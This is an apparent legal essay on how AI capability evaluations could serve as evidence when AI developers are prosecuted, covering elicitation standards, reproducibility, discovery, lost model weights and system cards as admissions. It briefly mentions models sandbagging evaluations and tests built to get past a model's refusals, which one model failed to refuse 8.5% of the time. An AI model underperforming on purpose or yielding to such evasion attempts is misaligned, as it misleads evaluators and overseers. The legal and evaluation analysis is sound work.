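There is no settled rule for how hard an expert should try. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that finding dangerous capabilities means testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". That makes sense if the aim is to avoid missing a danger. In a criminal trial, the expert must also be able to show that she found the ability in the model that the developer is charged with deploying.

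The Singapore Consensus treats the worst behaviour found in a test as a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and says that current tests can't rule out a given dangerous capability. It asks evaluators to record the version of the system, the elicitation procedure, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the test to real risk. It is a research agenda, not a legal standard, but a defence lawyer could turn that list into questions for cross-examination.

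The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is more demanding. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. Their elicitation must match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model, as well as the way the developers expect customers to use it. The methods the Code mentions include more computing time, tools, better prompts and further training. It also expects testers to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power and staff, and usually at least 20 working days.

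Developers don't have to follow the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing against them on 2 August 2026. An expert in an American trial could still cite the Code as evidence that serious testers use further training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the methods that eight developers have reported with the Code's requirements, which would help either side argue about what is normal in the industry.

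But the Code would also help the defence. It defines elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities" so that testers can measure everything the model could probably attain. Whether the testers revealed an ability or enhanced one hardly matters to a regulator trying to prevent accidents, but a developer facing prison would cite the word "enhance" to argue that the testers had made the model more capable.

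### What happened when publishers used adversarial prompts

Courts have already heard a version of this argument in copyright cases. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, attaching examples of OpenAI's models reproducing its articles. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says New York Times 'hacked' ChatGPT to build copyright lawsuit* (2024), OpenAI accused the newspaper of using "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms of use. In the same filing, quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI said that the Times had needed "tens of thousands of attempts", exploited a bug and fed the model parts of the articles it wanted back.

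A developer on trial for the example offence would make nearly the same complaints about the number of attempts, the hints and the abnormal use. The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). The newspaper had a point about relevance if the question is whether OpenAI copied the articles in training, because even one strange output might be evidence of copying. The number of attempts matters more if the question is whether ordinary readers would use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper.

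Judge Sidney Stein ruled on the motion in March 2025 without settling the dispute. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows AI lawsuits, notes that OpenAI and Microsoft had sought dismissal of the direct infringement claims only on the ground that some were too old. *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that he let those claims continue, along with claims that the companies had contributed to users' infringement, and dismissed some others. Judges generally assume at this stage that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the Times did not yet have to prove that its prompting was fair.

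In a related case that October, Stein let authors continue with their claims about ChatGPT's outputs, relying on just two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025)). Two outputs can be enough to start a civil case, but a prosecutor would need to show how the testers got their outputs and whether they could get them again.

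In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), adversarial prompting helped the developer. A group of authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria found that even prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training data produced no more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. He concluded that the models could not reproduce enough of the text to matter, and ruled for Meta on the training claim. A developer facing criminal charges might likewise hire capable attackers and show the jury how little they achieved. The jury would then have to consider whether the attackers had really tried.

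### The model as sold or the model under attack

The example offence covers deploying a model "able" to break into systems, but its definition doesn't specify who is using the model. If "able" refers to the model as deployed, the 200 failures with plain prompts are the most relevant result and the 40 successes are evidence about something the developer never released, unless the product comes with tools like the expert's. If it refers to what a competent adversary could do with the model, the 40 successes may be the best evidence in the case. American courts traditionally resolve serious doubts about what a criminal statute means in favour of the accused, so a prosecutor who relied mainly on the trained version could lose before the jury considered any of the test results.

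A legislature that wants to cover altered models therefore has to say so. It could borrow from the Code of Practice, where "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. That definition suits risk management but is too loose for a criminal charge, because a developer needs to know which versions could make it criminally liable.

The statute would also have to describe the attacker. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe an outside attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A criminal statute could set a similar limit on what testers may do to a model. The expert would then have to record her staff, time and spending, and the jury could decide whether an attacker within that limit could have got the same result. The limit would also need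 a date, since methods found after release could let the same attacker do much more.

The adversary test makes most sense when a developer publishes the weights, because the people who download them can do everything the expert did. For a model that stays on the developer's computers, a fairer test would use the deployed configuration and let the testers attack its safeguards as a real user could. The testers could train the model further only if the developer offers that option to customers.

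## Can the defence repeat the test?

Anyone who doubted the government's expert in Olofson's case could have fired the rifle again. A developer charged with the example offence would want its own expert to repeat the example test, in which the model, given added tools, broke in on 3 of 200 runs. That expert may find that the same prompts now give different answers, that the version on trial no longer exists, or that the testers won't show her their questions.

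She also has to decide what counts as repeating the test, because people use "reproducible" in at least three senses. The model might produce the same output again, typing the same commands in the same order. It might succeed at the same rate even though the individual runs differ. Or a different test, with other target systems and tools, might lead to the same conclusion about what the model can do. Identical output is the easiest to check but the least informative for a jury, since a badly designed test can give the same misleading answer every time.

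### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same text.

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting at which the software always picks the most likely token. A server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the software picks, and the text after it may change too. *GYROval* (2026),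 a paper on measuring language models' cultural values, cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. When the company used software that removed the effect of batching, all 1,000 answers were identical. An expert who controls the computers may therefore be able to repeat an output exactly, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't. *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on testing translation and grammar, notes that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero.

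Agents vary more, because each step depends on the steps before it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had agents attempt 500 software repairs ten times in each of 12 set-ups, or 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Two attempts at the same repair often diverged within the first few percent of the text and went on to try different solutions. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make these agents' scores any steadier. *M-GATE* describes that setting as greatly reducing variation, which may be true of short answers.

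Setting the temperature to zero made one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, perform worse. In one set-up, it solved 31.4% of the tasks at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero. A defence expert who chose zero to make her test look rigorous might therefore understate what the model can do, and the prosecutor should ask why she changed the setting.

### When a repeat contradicts the first result

If the defence's expert repeats the 200 runs with tools and records no break-ins, the developer's lawyer would still have no good grounds for telling the jury that the prosecution's result failed to replicate. The difference between three successes and none is too small to show that, just as it was too small to show that the tools helped. The defence would need roughly 350 runs without a success for the usual 5% test to show a conflict with the prosecution's result.

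The 40 successes after further training are easier to check. If the true success rate is 20%, a repeat of 200 runs should give between 29 and 51 successes about 95% of the time, so a result of 10 would need explaining. All these figures assume the runs are independent. If the three break-ins with tools were all on one system, the defence should concentrate its repeats on that system.

A live demonstration in court would prove very little. When Bjarnason and colleagues looked at five attempts per task in one set-up, DeepSWE-preview succeeded every time on 15.5% of the tasks and at least once on 52.9%, so its results were mixed on 37.4%. On a task like that, the developer could show the jury a failure and the prosecutor could show it a success without either cheating.

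### Keeping hold of the model

Customers reach a hosted model by its name, and the name can stay the same while the developer changes the system behind it. The developer might replace the weights, rewrite the standing instructions, tighten the filters or compress the model to save money, and may not tell anyone. A test in March and a repeat in September could therefore test different systems. Afroze, in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (2026), points out that courts can't tell whether published validation applies to the evidence before them unless they know which version produced that evidence.

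The best protection is a stored copy of the weights. The expert can identify the copy by its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and with modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If the expert recorded the hash on the day of the test, the defence can recalculate it before trial to confirm that it has the same weights. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify electronic copies this way, usually without testifying.

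The prosecutor needs the developer's deployment logs to show that the public was using those weights, because a matching hash doesn't show this. The expert should also keep the instructions, settings, tools and filters, the software that ran the model, and a copy of each target system as it was before the first run. Without that copy, a routine security update to a target could make a successful attack fail when the defence repeats it. Full records of the runs let the defence check whether each break-in was real, even if nobody can repeat the runs.

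### What the accused can demand

The courts refused to give Olofson the government's testing procedures, but a developer would have a stronger claim to them.

Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets the accused inspect documents, data and objects that the government holds if they are material to preparing the defence or the prosecutor plans to use them in the main case. The accused can inspect the results and reports of scientific tests on similar terms. The prosecutor must also provide a complete statement of each expert's opinions and the reasons for them.

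The 200 failures with plain prompts should fall within this rule. So should the grading rules and test questions, because nobody can check a success without them. Discarded prompts are harder to get. Rule 16 generally doesn't cover internal documents that government agents write while investigating a case, and a prosecutor may argue that the same applies to prompts an expert discarded.

*Brady* may fill this gap. If 19 prompts failed before one worked, that history favours the accused. Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the duty to disclose extends to favourable evidence known only to others acting on the government's behalf in the case, so the prosecutor can't avoid disclosing the failures by leaving them on the laboratory's computers. But the prosecutor initially decides what is favourable and important enough to disclose, and may not realise that failed prompts matter, so the defence should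 ask for them specifically.

If the accused obtains documents or test reports from the prosecutor under Rule 16, the prosecutor can usually demand the defence's own documents and reports that it intends to use at trial. The accused doesn't normally have to hand over private tests that it won't use. A developer could have five experts each repeat the test and call only the one who got the lowest score, and the prosecutor might never learn about the other four.

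### Who can afford to repeat it

An accused developer has the weights, the computers and engineers who know the model better than anyone else in court. To repeat the test, it mainly needs the testers' material, such as the target systems, the scorer and any examples they used to train the model further.

An executive who left the company before the charges doesn't have the model's weights or the test records. Her former employer does, and it may be cooperating with prosecutors to protect itself. Rule 16 and *Brady* don't cover material that only the company holds. She can ask for a subpoena under Rule 17, but under *United States v. Nixon* (1974) she would have to identify the material specifically and show that it is relevant and admissible, which is difficult with test records she has never seen. The federal judiciary published proposed changes to Rule 17 for comment in August 2025.

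A start-up might also face charges for deploying another company's model. If the weights are public, the start-up can download them and run whatever tests it likes. If they aren't, it may have only a customer's access to the supplier's current version, under terms that forbid hacking.

The cost of computing depends mostly on the length of the runs. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded attempts that used an average of about 426,000 tokens each. At that length, all 600 runs in the example test would cost about $1,300, assuming a price of $5 per million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues set a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt for hacking exercises, and at that limit the 600 runs could cost $150,000. The further training and the experts' time would cost extra. If the accused can't pay, a judge can approve public money for experts under the Criminal Justice Act, but the Act caps the amount unless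 the circuit's chief judge agrees to more. The capped amount might pay for someone to read the transcripts, but probably not for a full repeat of a long test.

### Access to the software in *Pickett*

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court decided how far the defence may examine software that an expert relies on. Two men had fired into a group of people in Jersey City in April 2017, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police found two guns and a ski mask along the men's escape route. The DNA on the guns didn't meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its TrueAllele program, whose results other courts have admitted as evidence, linked Pickett to one of the guns and to the mask.

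Mark Perlin, the co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days at a hearing on whether the method was generally accepted. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the program's source code, design documents, test records and bug reports. The company said the code was a trade secret, but offered to let a defence expert inspect it on a company computer while supervised and filmed, taking only handwritten notes. Any breach of these terms would bring an automatic $1 million penalty. The program had about 170,000 lines, and Perlin estimated that reading them all would take eight and a half years.

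The trial judge refused the defence's request, but the appeals court reversed. It held that the accused may have the code and related documents, under a protective order, if he first shows a particular need for them. Judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how well an order could protect the company's secrets, and any other factors unique to the case. The court left the terms of the order to the trial judge but criticised the automatic penalty and the rule allowing only handwritten notes.

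The state had relied on published studies and on rulings from elsewhere. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. Upturn, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, pointed out that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than all the validation studies the state cited. Eighteen courts had refused similar requests, but the appeals judges thought many of them had simply followed an early Pennsylvania decision, creating a "house of cards". They were more impressed by what outside reviewers had found in other forensic software, including errors in a breathalyser and in a DNA program that New York City later abandoned.

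The court also cited coding errors in STRmix, although it accepted that testing had revealed them before anyone examined the code. STRmix (2021) replied that some of the briefs had misdescribed its software. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that the prosecutor asked the court to reconsider, saying it had relied on incorrect information. In a later filing that Cybergenetics published, the state told New Jersey's Supreme Court that the judges had wrongly disregarded the validation studies. Afroze contrasts *Pickett* with decisions in Pennsylvania and California that went the other way, and argues that only a statute requiring disclosure would make access consistent.

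In an AI case, *Pickett* would help the defence most with the software around the model. The scorer is an ordinary program, and a mistake in a few lines of it could produce three false successes. An expert could read the model's billions of weights without learning whether it can break into anything, so the defence needs to be able to run the model. The prosecutor could argue that the New Jersey judges worried about DNA software partly because its results have no true value to check them against, whereas people can verify a break-in. That is a good argument for the three successes, but a poor one if the result is an AI grader's judgement that a model "greatly" speeds up research.

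### If the model no longer exists

Developers sometimes retire models within a year or two, and a prosecution can take longer. Keeping a copy is cheap, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one drive. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but a developer without such a policy might delete a retired model's weights.

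The Constitution gives the accused little protection when evidence is lost. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), police had tested drivers' breath without keeping samples. The Supreme Court held that the state must preserve evidence only if its value to the defence was apparent before it was lost and the accused can't reasonably get a comparable substitute.

*Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) went further. Police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who had been abducted and molested, so experts couldn't get useful results from stains on it. The Court held that losing evidence that might have helped the accused violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Larry Youngblood's conviction stood until 2000, when better DNA testing of the remaining evidence cleared him.

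*Illinois v. Fisher* (2004) is closer to the case of a retired model. Four tests had identified a bag of powder as cocaine. The accused then went on the run for more than ten years, and the police destroyed the bag during that time. The Court found no violation, because the police had followed their normal procedures. A prosecutor could cite *Fisher* to support using results from a model that nobody can run any more.

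If a government laboratory deleted its copy in a routine clean-up, the developer would probably have to prove bad faith. A newer model would be a poor substitute, since it might be more capable than the one in the charge. An accused developer that deleted the weights itself could hardly complain, and deleting them to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The former executive would be worst off, because her old employer isn't the government, so its deletion of the weights would not normally violate her constitutional rights. She could still argue that the expert's method is unreliable because nobody can check it.

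Some states are more generous to defendants. Under *State v. Ferguson* (1999), Tennessee judges consider how carelessly the evidence was lost, how important it was and how strong the rest of the case is, even if nobody acted in bad faith. English judges can stop a prosecution if the loss of evidence makes a fair trial impossible.

### The English presumption that the computer was right

English courts start by presuming that a computer was working properly. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to exclude a computer-produced document unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the contents. In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69, a change the Post Office had wanted, according to Law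 Gazette. Since 2000, the accused has had to show that the software may have malfunctioned before the prosecutor has to prove that it worked.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters (people who ran local post offices) of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the Post Office's faulty Horizon software. To rebut the presumption that the software worked correctly, a sub-postmaster would have needed evidence of faults in a system that only the Post Office and its supplier could properly inspect. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that Parliament passed a law quashing such convictions in May 2024.

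According to BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that changing the presumption would not prevent them. The ministry has a point, since a rule about the burden of proof helps little if one side hides the records. But the presumption also gives prosecutors less reason to look for faults.

In the example test, it could lead an English court to assume that the scorer and the logging software worked. It wouldn't establish that the targets were well defended or that three successes in 200 make a model "able" to break in. For an AI grader, even the meaning of "working properly" is unclear, because the grader can operate exactly as designed and still misjudge a run.

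Reform has been slow. The government asked for views by April 2025 on changes that would cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. It classed breathalyser readouts as merely recorded, although New Jersey's reviewers had found errors in breathalyser code. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project, proposed shifting the burden to the prosecution and scrutinising complex probabilistic systems more closely than simple regulated devices.

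In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. If the accused had reasonable grounds to challenge computer evidence, the court would have needed to be "reasonably satisfied" that it was reliable before admitting it. Westminster Brief records that opposition speakers supported her. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) quotes Baroness Kidron asking how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged". But Lord Arbuthnot, who had met the minister, said the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, which left the presumption in place.

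### Tests too dangerous to show

Access is harder still when the test contains a working attack on software that hospitals use, or instructions for making a virus. If a government institute ran the test with help from an intelligence agency, some of the material may also be classified. Federal courts handle classified material under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, in roughly these steps:

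1. At the government's request, the judge issues an order protecting any classified material that the defence receives. Defence lawyers normally need a security clearance to see it.
2. The prosecutor can ask to delete classified details from that material, or to replace them with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. The judge can consider the request without the defence present.
3. The accused must give advance notice of any classified information that they expect to reveal at trial.
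4. The judge decides what is relevant and admissible, at a private hearing if the attorney general certifies that a public one might reveal secrets.
5. The prosecutor can offer a summary or admission in place of the admissible material. The judge must accept it if the accused would keep "substantially the same ability" to make a defence.
6. If the judge rejects the substitute and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the accused can't reveal the information. The judge then normally dismisses the charge, but can choose a lesser remedy, such as striking out a witness's testimony.

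The government may therefore have to choose between keeping its hacking questions secret and continuing the prosecution. The Act doesn't let the prosecutor show the jury evidence while hiding it from the accused. It also doesn't apply in state courts or to information that the government hasn't classified, which includes most trade secrets and a private laboratory's dangerous results.

A federal judge can limit disclosure of unclassified material under Rule 16 for good cause. An order might let named experts see the test questions but forbid them to copy the questions or pass them to the people who train the developer's next model. Federal law already sets a stricter rule for child abuse images. The material stays with the government or the court, and the defence must have ample opportunity to examine it at a government facility.

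In a secure room for AI testing, the defence's expert should be able to run the model, change the prompts, keep electronic notes and consult other approved specialists. She should also be able to work without the prosecutor watching, since her choice of tests would reveal the defence's strategy. If she can only look at the results under supervision, she has much the same problem as the expert in *Pickett*.

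### Can a jury weigh a test it may not see?

Closing the courtroom would keep dangerous details from the public while letting the jury see them, but the Constitution makes this difficult. In *Waller v. Georgia* (1984), a judge had closed an entire seven-day pre-trial hearing to protect people's privacy, although playing the sensitive recordings took less than two and a half hours. The Supreme Court held that anyone who wants a closed hearing must show an overriding interest that openness would probably harm. The closure must be no broader than necessary, and the judge must consider alternatives and make findings that justify closing the hearing. The public has its own right to attend criminal trials, so the prosecutor and the developer can't just agree to keep everyone out.

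A judge might close the court while an expert explains an unfixed flaw, but probably not for all of her evidence. A tester's wish to keep questions out of future models' training data is a weaker reason to close it, because the tester can write new questions. In some espionage trials, witnesses have referred to secret passages in documents by number while the jurors followed in their own copies. The judge in *United States v. Rosen* (2007) rejected a broad version of this method because it would in effect have closed much of the trial.

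Sometimes the jury will get only a summary. For the example offence, jurors could probably do without the attack code, which few of them would understand. But they should see the instructions the testers gave the model, to check for hints. They also need enough detail about the target to judge whether it was well defended. If the software's maker fixes the flaw before the trial and users install the update, the expert may be able to show everything openly, whereas instructions for making a virus would stay dangerous.

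A summary is fairer if experts for both sides have examined the full test and can tell the jury where they disagree. A summary works badly when the two sides dispute how hard the questions were. If jurors hear only that a model passed "a difficult research task", they have no way to judge the expert's opinion. A prosecutor who can't show them a comparable task may have to leave that test out of the case.

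## Can a developer's own findings convict it or its executives?

A developer usually tests its models more than anyone else does. It publishes many of the results in a system card, a long report released with a new model that describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. If the developer wrote there that its model can do what the statute forbids, a prosecutor could read those words to the jury alongside the results of the example test, or instead of them.

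### Using the company's words against it

The hearsay rule normally excludes a statement made outside the trial if someone offers it to prove that its contents are true. But under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement isn't hearsay when the other side offers it against that party. For a company, this covers statements by its authorised spokespeople and statements by any employee about matters within the scope of their job, made while they still work there. An engineer's message to a colleague therefore counts, as does the system card.

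A statement can be admitted against the party that made it even if the speaker didn't see what happened. *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978) was a civil case about a boy's injuries and a wolf that an employee of the centre kept at his home. The employee hadn't seen the incident, but he left his boss a note saying that the wolf had bitten a child. The appeals court held that the note was admissible against both him and the centre. Likewise, a developer couldn't keep its system card out of evidence by arguing that the person who wrote it never watched the hacking test.

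The company probably couldn't insist on the Rule 702 reliability check either, because the committee that drafted the rules wanted parties' own statements to be largely free of the restrictions on opinion evidence. The jury might therefore hear a conclusion as the company's own even if a judge would not let a hired expert give it.

A company that wants the jury to hear its own reassuring findings can't use the hearsay exception and must normally call a witness, whom the prosecutor can cross-examine. But if the prosecutor reads out one passage of a report, Rule 106 lets the defence add any other passage that the jury should in fairness consider with it, even if that passage would otherwise be hearsay.

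In the United States, a company also can't refuse to hand over records on the ground that they would incriminate it. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it required a man who controlled two small companies to produce their records even if they incriminated him personally, though prosecutors could not tell the jury that he had handed them over. English law lets a company claim the privilege, but it gives less protection to documents that already existed when the authorities asked for them.

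A court can convict a company without convicting any of its executives. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites *New York Central v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court held a railway criminally responsible for what its employees did in the course of their work. The paper notes that people still argue about whether fines can deter a company, since it cannot be imprisoned.

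### Why executives are harder to convict

An executive can object that the system card isn't her statement. In the wolf case, the centre's directors discussed the bite at a meeting the employee didn't attend. The court held that the minutes were admissible against the centre but not against him.

The card counts as her statement if she wrote, signed or clearly adopted it, perhaps by repeating its findings at the launch. Her engineers' statements are harder to admit against her because they work for the company, not for her. Some courts admit such statements against an executive who personally directed the employee's work, as the Second Circuit did in *Zaken v. Boerer* (1992).

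The prosecutor could also use the hearsay exception for business records, which covers records that staff routinely make at the time of the events they describe, unless there is reason to distrust them. The exception applies against any defendant, and it suits a log of test runs much better than a report written for the public.

An email with the test results attached could also show that the executive knew about the risk, which matters if the offence requires recklessness. The judge would tell the jurors to use the email only to decide what she knew. They would need other evidence that the model had the capability.

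In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court doubted that jurors can always disregard evidence when told to. George Bruton was tried for robbery alongside another man, who had confessed to a postal inspector that they did it together. The other man didn't testify, so Bruton couldn't cross-examine him. The judge told the jury to ignore the confession when considering Bruton's guilt, but the Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough and reversed his conviction.

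Suppose a developer's representative told investigators that the chief scientist knew the model could hack. If the company and the scientist stood trial together, *Bruton* would probably bar the unedited statement. The prosecutor could ask for separate trials or try to edit out the scientist's name. In *Samia v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed a confession that had been edited to refer to "the other person" instead of naming the co-defendant.

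*Bruton* would help the scientist much less against a system card. Federal appeals courts generally apply it only to "testimonial" statements (roughly, those made to investigators or for use in court), and a system card seldom contains accusations against named people. She would therefore have to rely on the ordinary hearsay rule. Even if the company pleaded guilty and admitted the capability, she could generally still make the prosecutor prove it at her own trial.

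### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI made three statements in four weeks about GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, and some would be much more useful to a prosecutor than others. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

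On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The statement would be good evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk, but very weak evidence that the model could hack. Developers have good reason to act before they are sure, because unnecessary safeguards usually do much less harm than a disaster. A developer that takes precautions whenever the chance of a capability reaches 10% will often do so for models that lack it.

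On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) used firmer wording: "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold." It said that, given suitable tools and access, the model could find new flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to use them "without a person guiding each step". On 3 September, the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dropped "believe" and stated that Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

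That is very close to the wording of the example offence. The timing also helps the prosecutor. Federal courts don't normally let a jury convict on an uncorroborated confession, but *Warszower v. United States* (1941) exempts statements made before the crime. OpenAI published its first firm finding two days before the release.

The test results behind the finding would be more persuasive than the label. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. That score is weak evidence that it can find unknown ones. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser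 and ran commands on the computer underneath. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the system.

OpenAI was reporting the two V8 flaws to the software's maintainers. A maintainer could testify that the flaws were new, which would prove that element without relying on OpenAI's opinion.

The defence would ask what the experts did in the assessments they led, because the charge would fail if they had guided the model through each step. It would also rely on a caption stating that the Astra results shown reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, "not the default production configuration". OpenAI planned to give the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, so it could argue that it never deployed them to the public.

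The prosecutor could answer that giving a model to outside testers is still deployment, or that ordinary users could get past the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking tests designed to get around its refusals. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, although filters outside the model might have caught some of those.

### What Anthropic's biology findings would prove

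Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" but that it falls short of CB-2, a judgement the company held "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, it wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" but not CB-2.

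Neither statement would prove anything about hacking under the example offence. But suppose the law had a similar offence of deploying a model able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A statement that "We judge that the model has" the capability would be close to an admission. A statement that "We treat" the model as having it may only describe which safeguards Anthropic chose, so it would be better evidence that the company knew of a risk than that the model had the capability.

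Anthropic tested Opus 5.5's hacking ability and saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities", which the defence would want the jury to hear. But Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the card. The example offence requires unknown flaws, not new kinds of attack, and a model could break in through an unknown flaw using a technique that hackers have known for decades.

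Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results that both sides could use. Teams used the model to work on scenarios involving phages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders assessed their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Those are estimates and impressions, and a prosecutor would still need a comparison with people who didn't have the model.

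Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that nobody knows what score would have changed it. This is a serious problem for anyone using the decision in court, because if the company can't say where the line is, its finding that a model fell below it doesn't show how close the model came. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, also notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work, which would make them hard for another expert to repeat.

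### How the defence would attack the findings

The defence's best argument about caution applies to conclusions like "cannot rule out". It works poorly against particular results, such as a working exploit, because caution might lead a company to overestimate the exploit's danger but doesn't affect whether it works.

The defence could also say that the company exaggerated to impress customers. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a critic who said Anthropic's report "smells overhyped" and complained that it wasn't clear "what role humans played". The human role bears directly on whether the model needed step-by-step help. But a company that tells the jury its safety report was sales talk invites questions about whether it misled investors, and California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

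Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's claims. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a "leap" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had compared rival models with an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

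The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

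A defence lawyer might present this as proof that Anthropic had oversold its model. That wouldn't help much under the example offence, which doesn't require a large improvement over earlier models. A developer can exaggerate the improvement and still be right that its model can hack. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, and doubted the size of the improvement mainly because earlier models were already very good.

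Developers also make mistakes. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company corrected Astra's published scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. The prosecutor would answer that the error had nothing to do with hacking, but should still call an engineer who can explain how OpenAI checked the hacking results.

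The company's thresholds may also differ from the statute's. OpenAI chose its own definition of "Critical", and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company updated its threshold for novel weapons in August. An unchanged model could therefore be on different sides of a threshold in different months.

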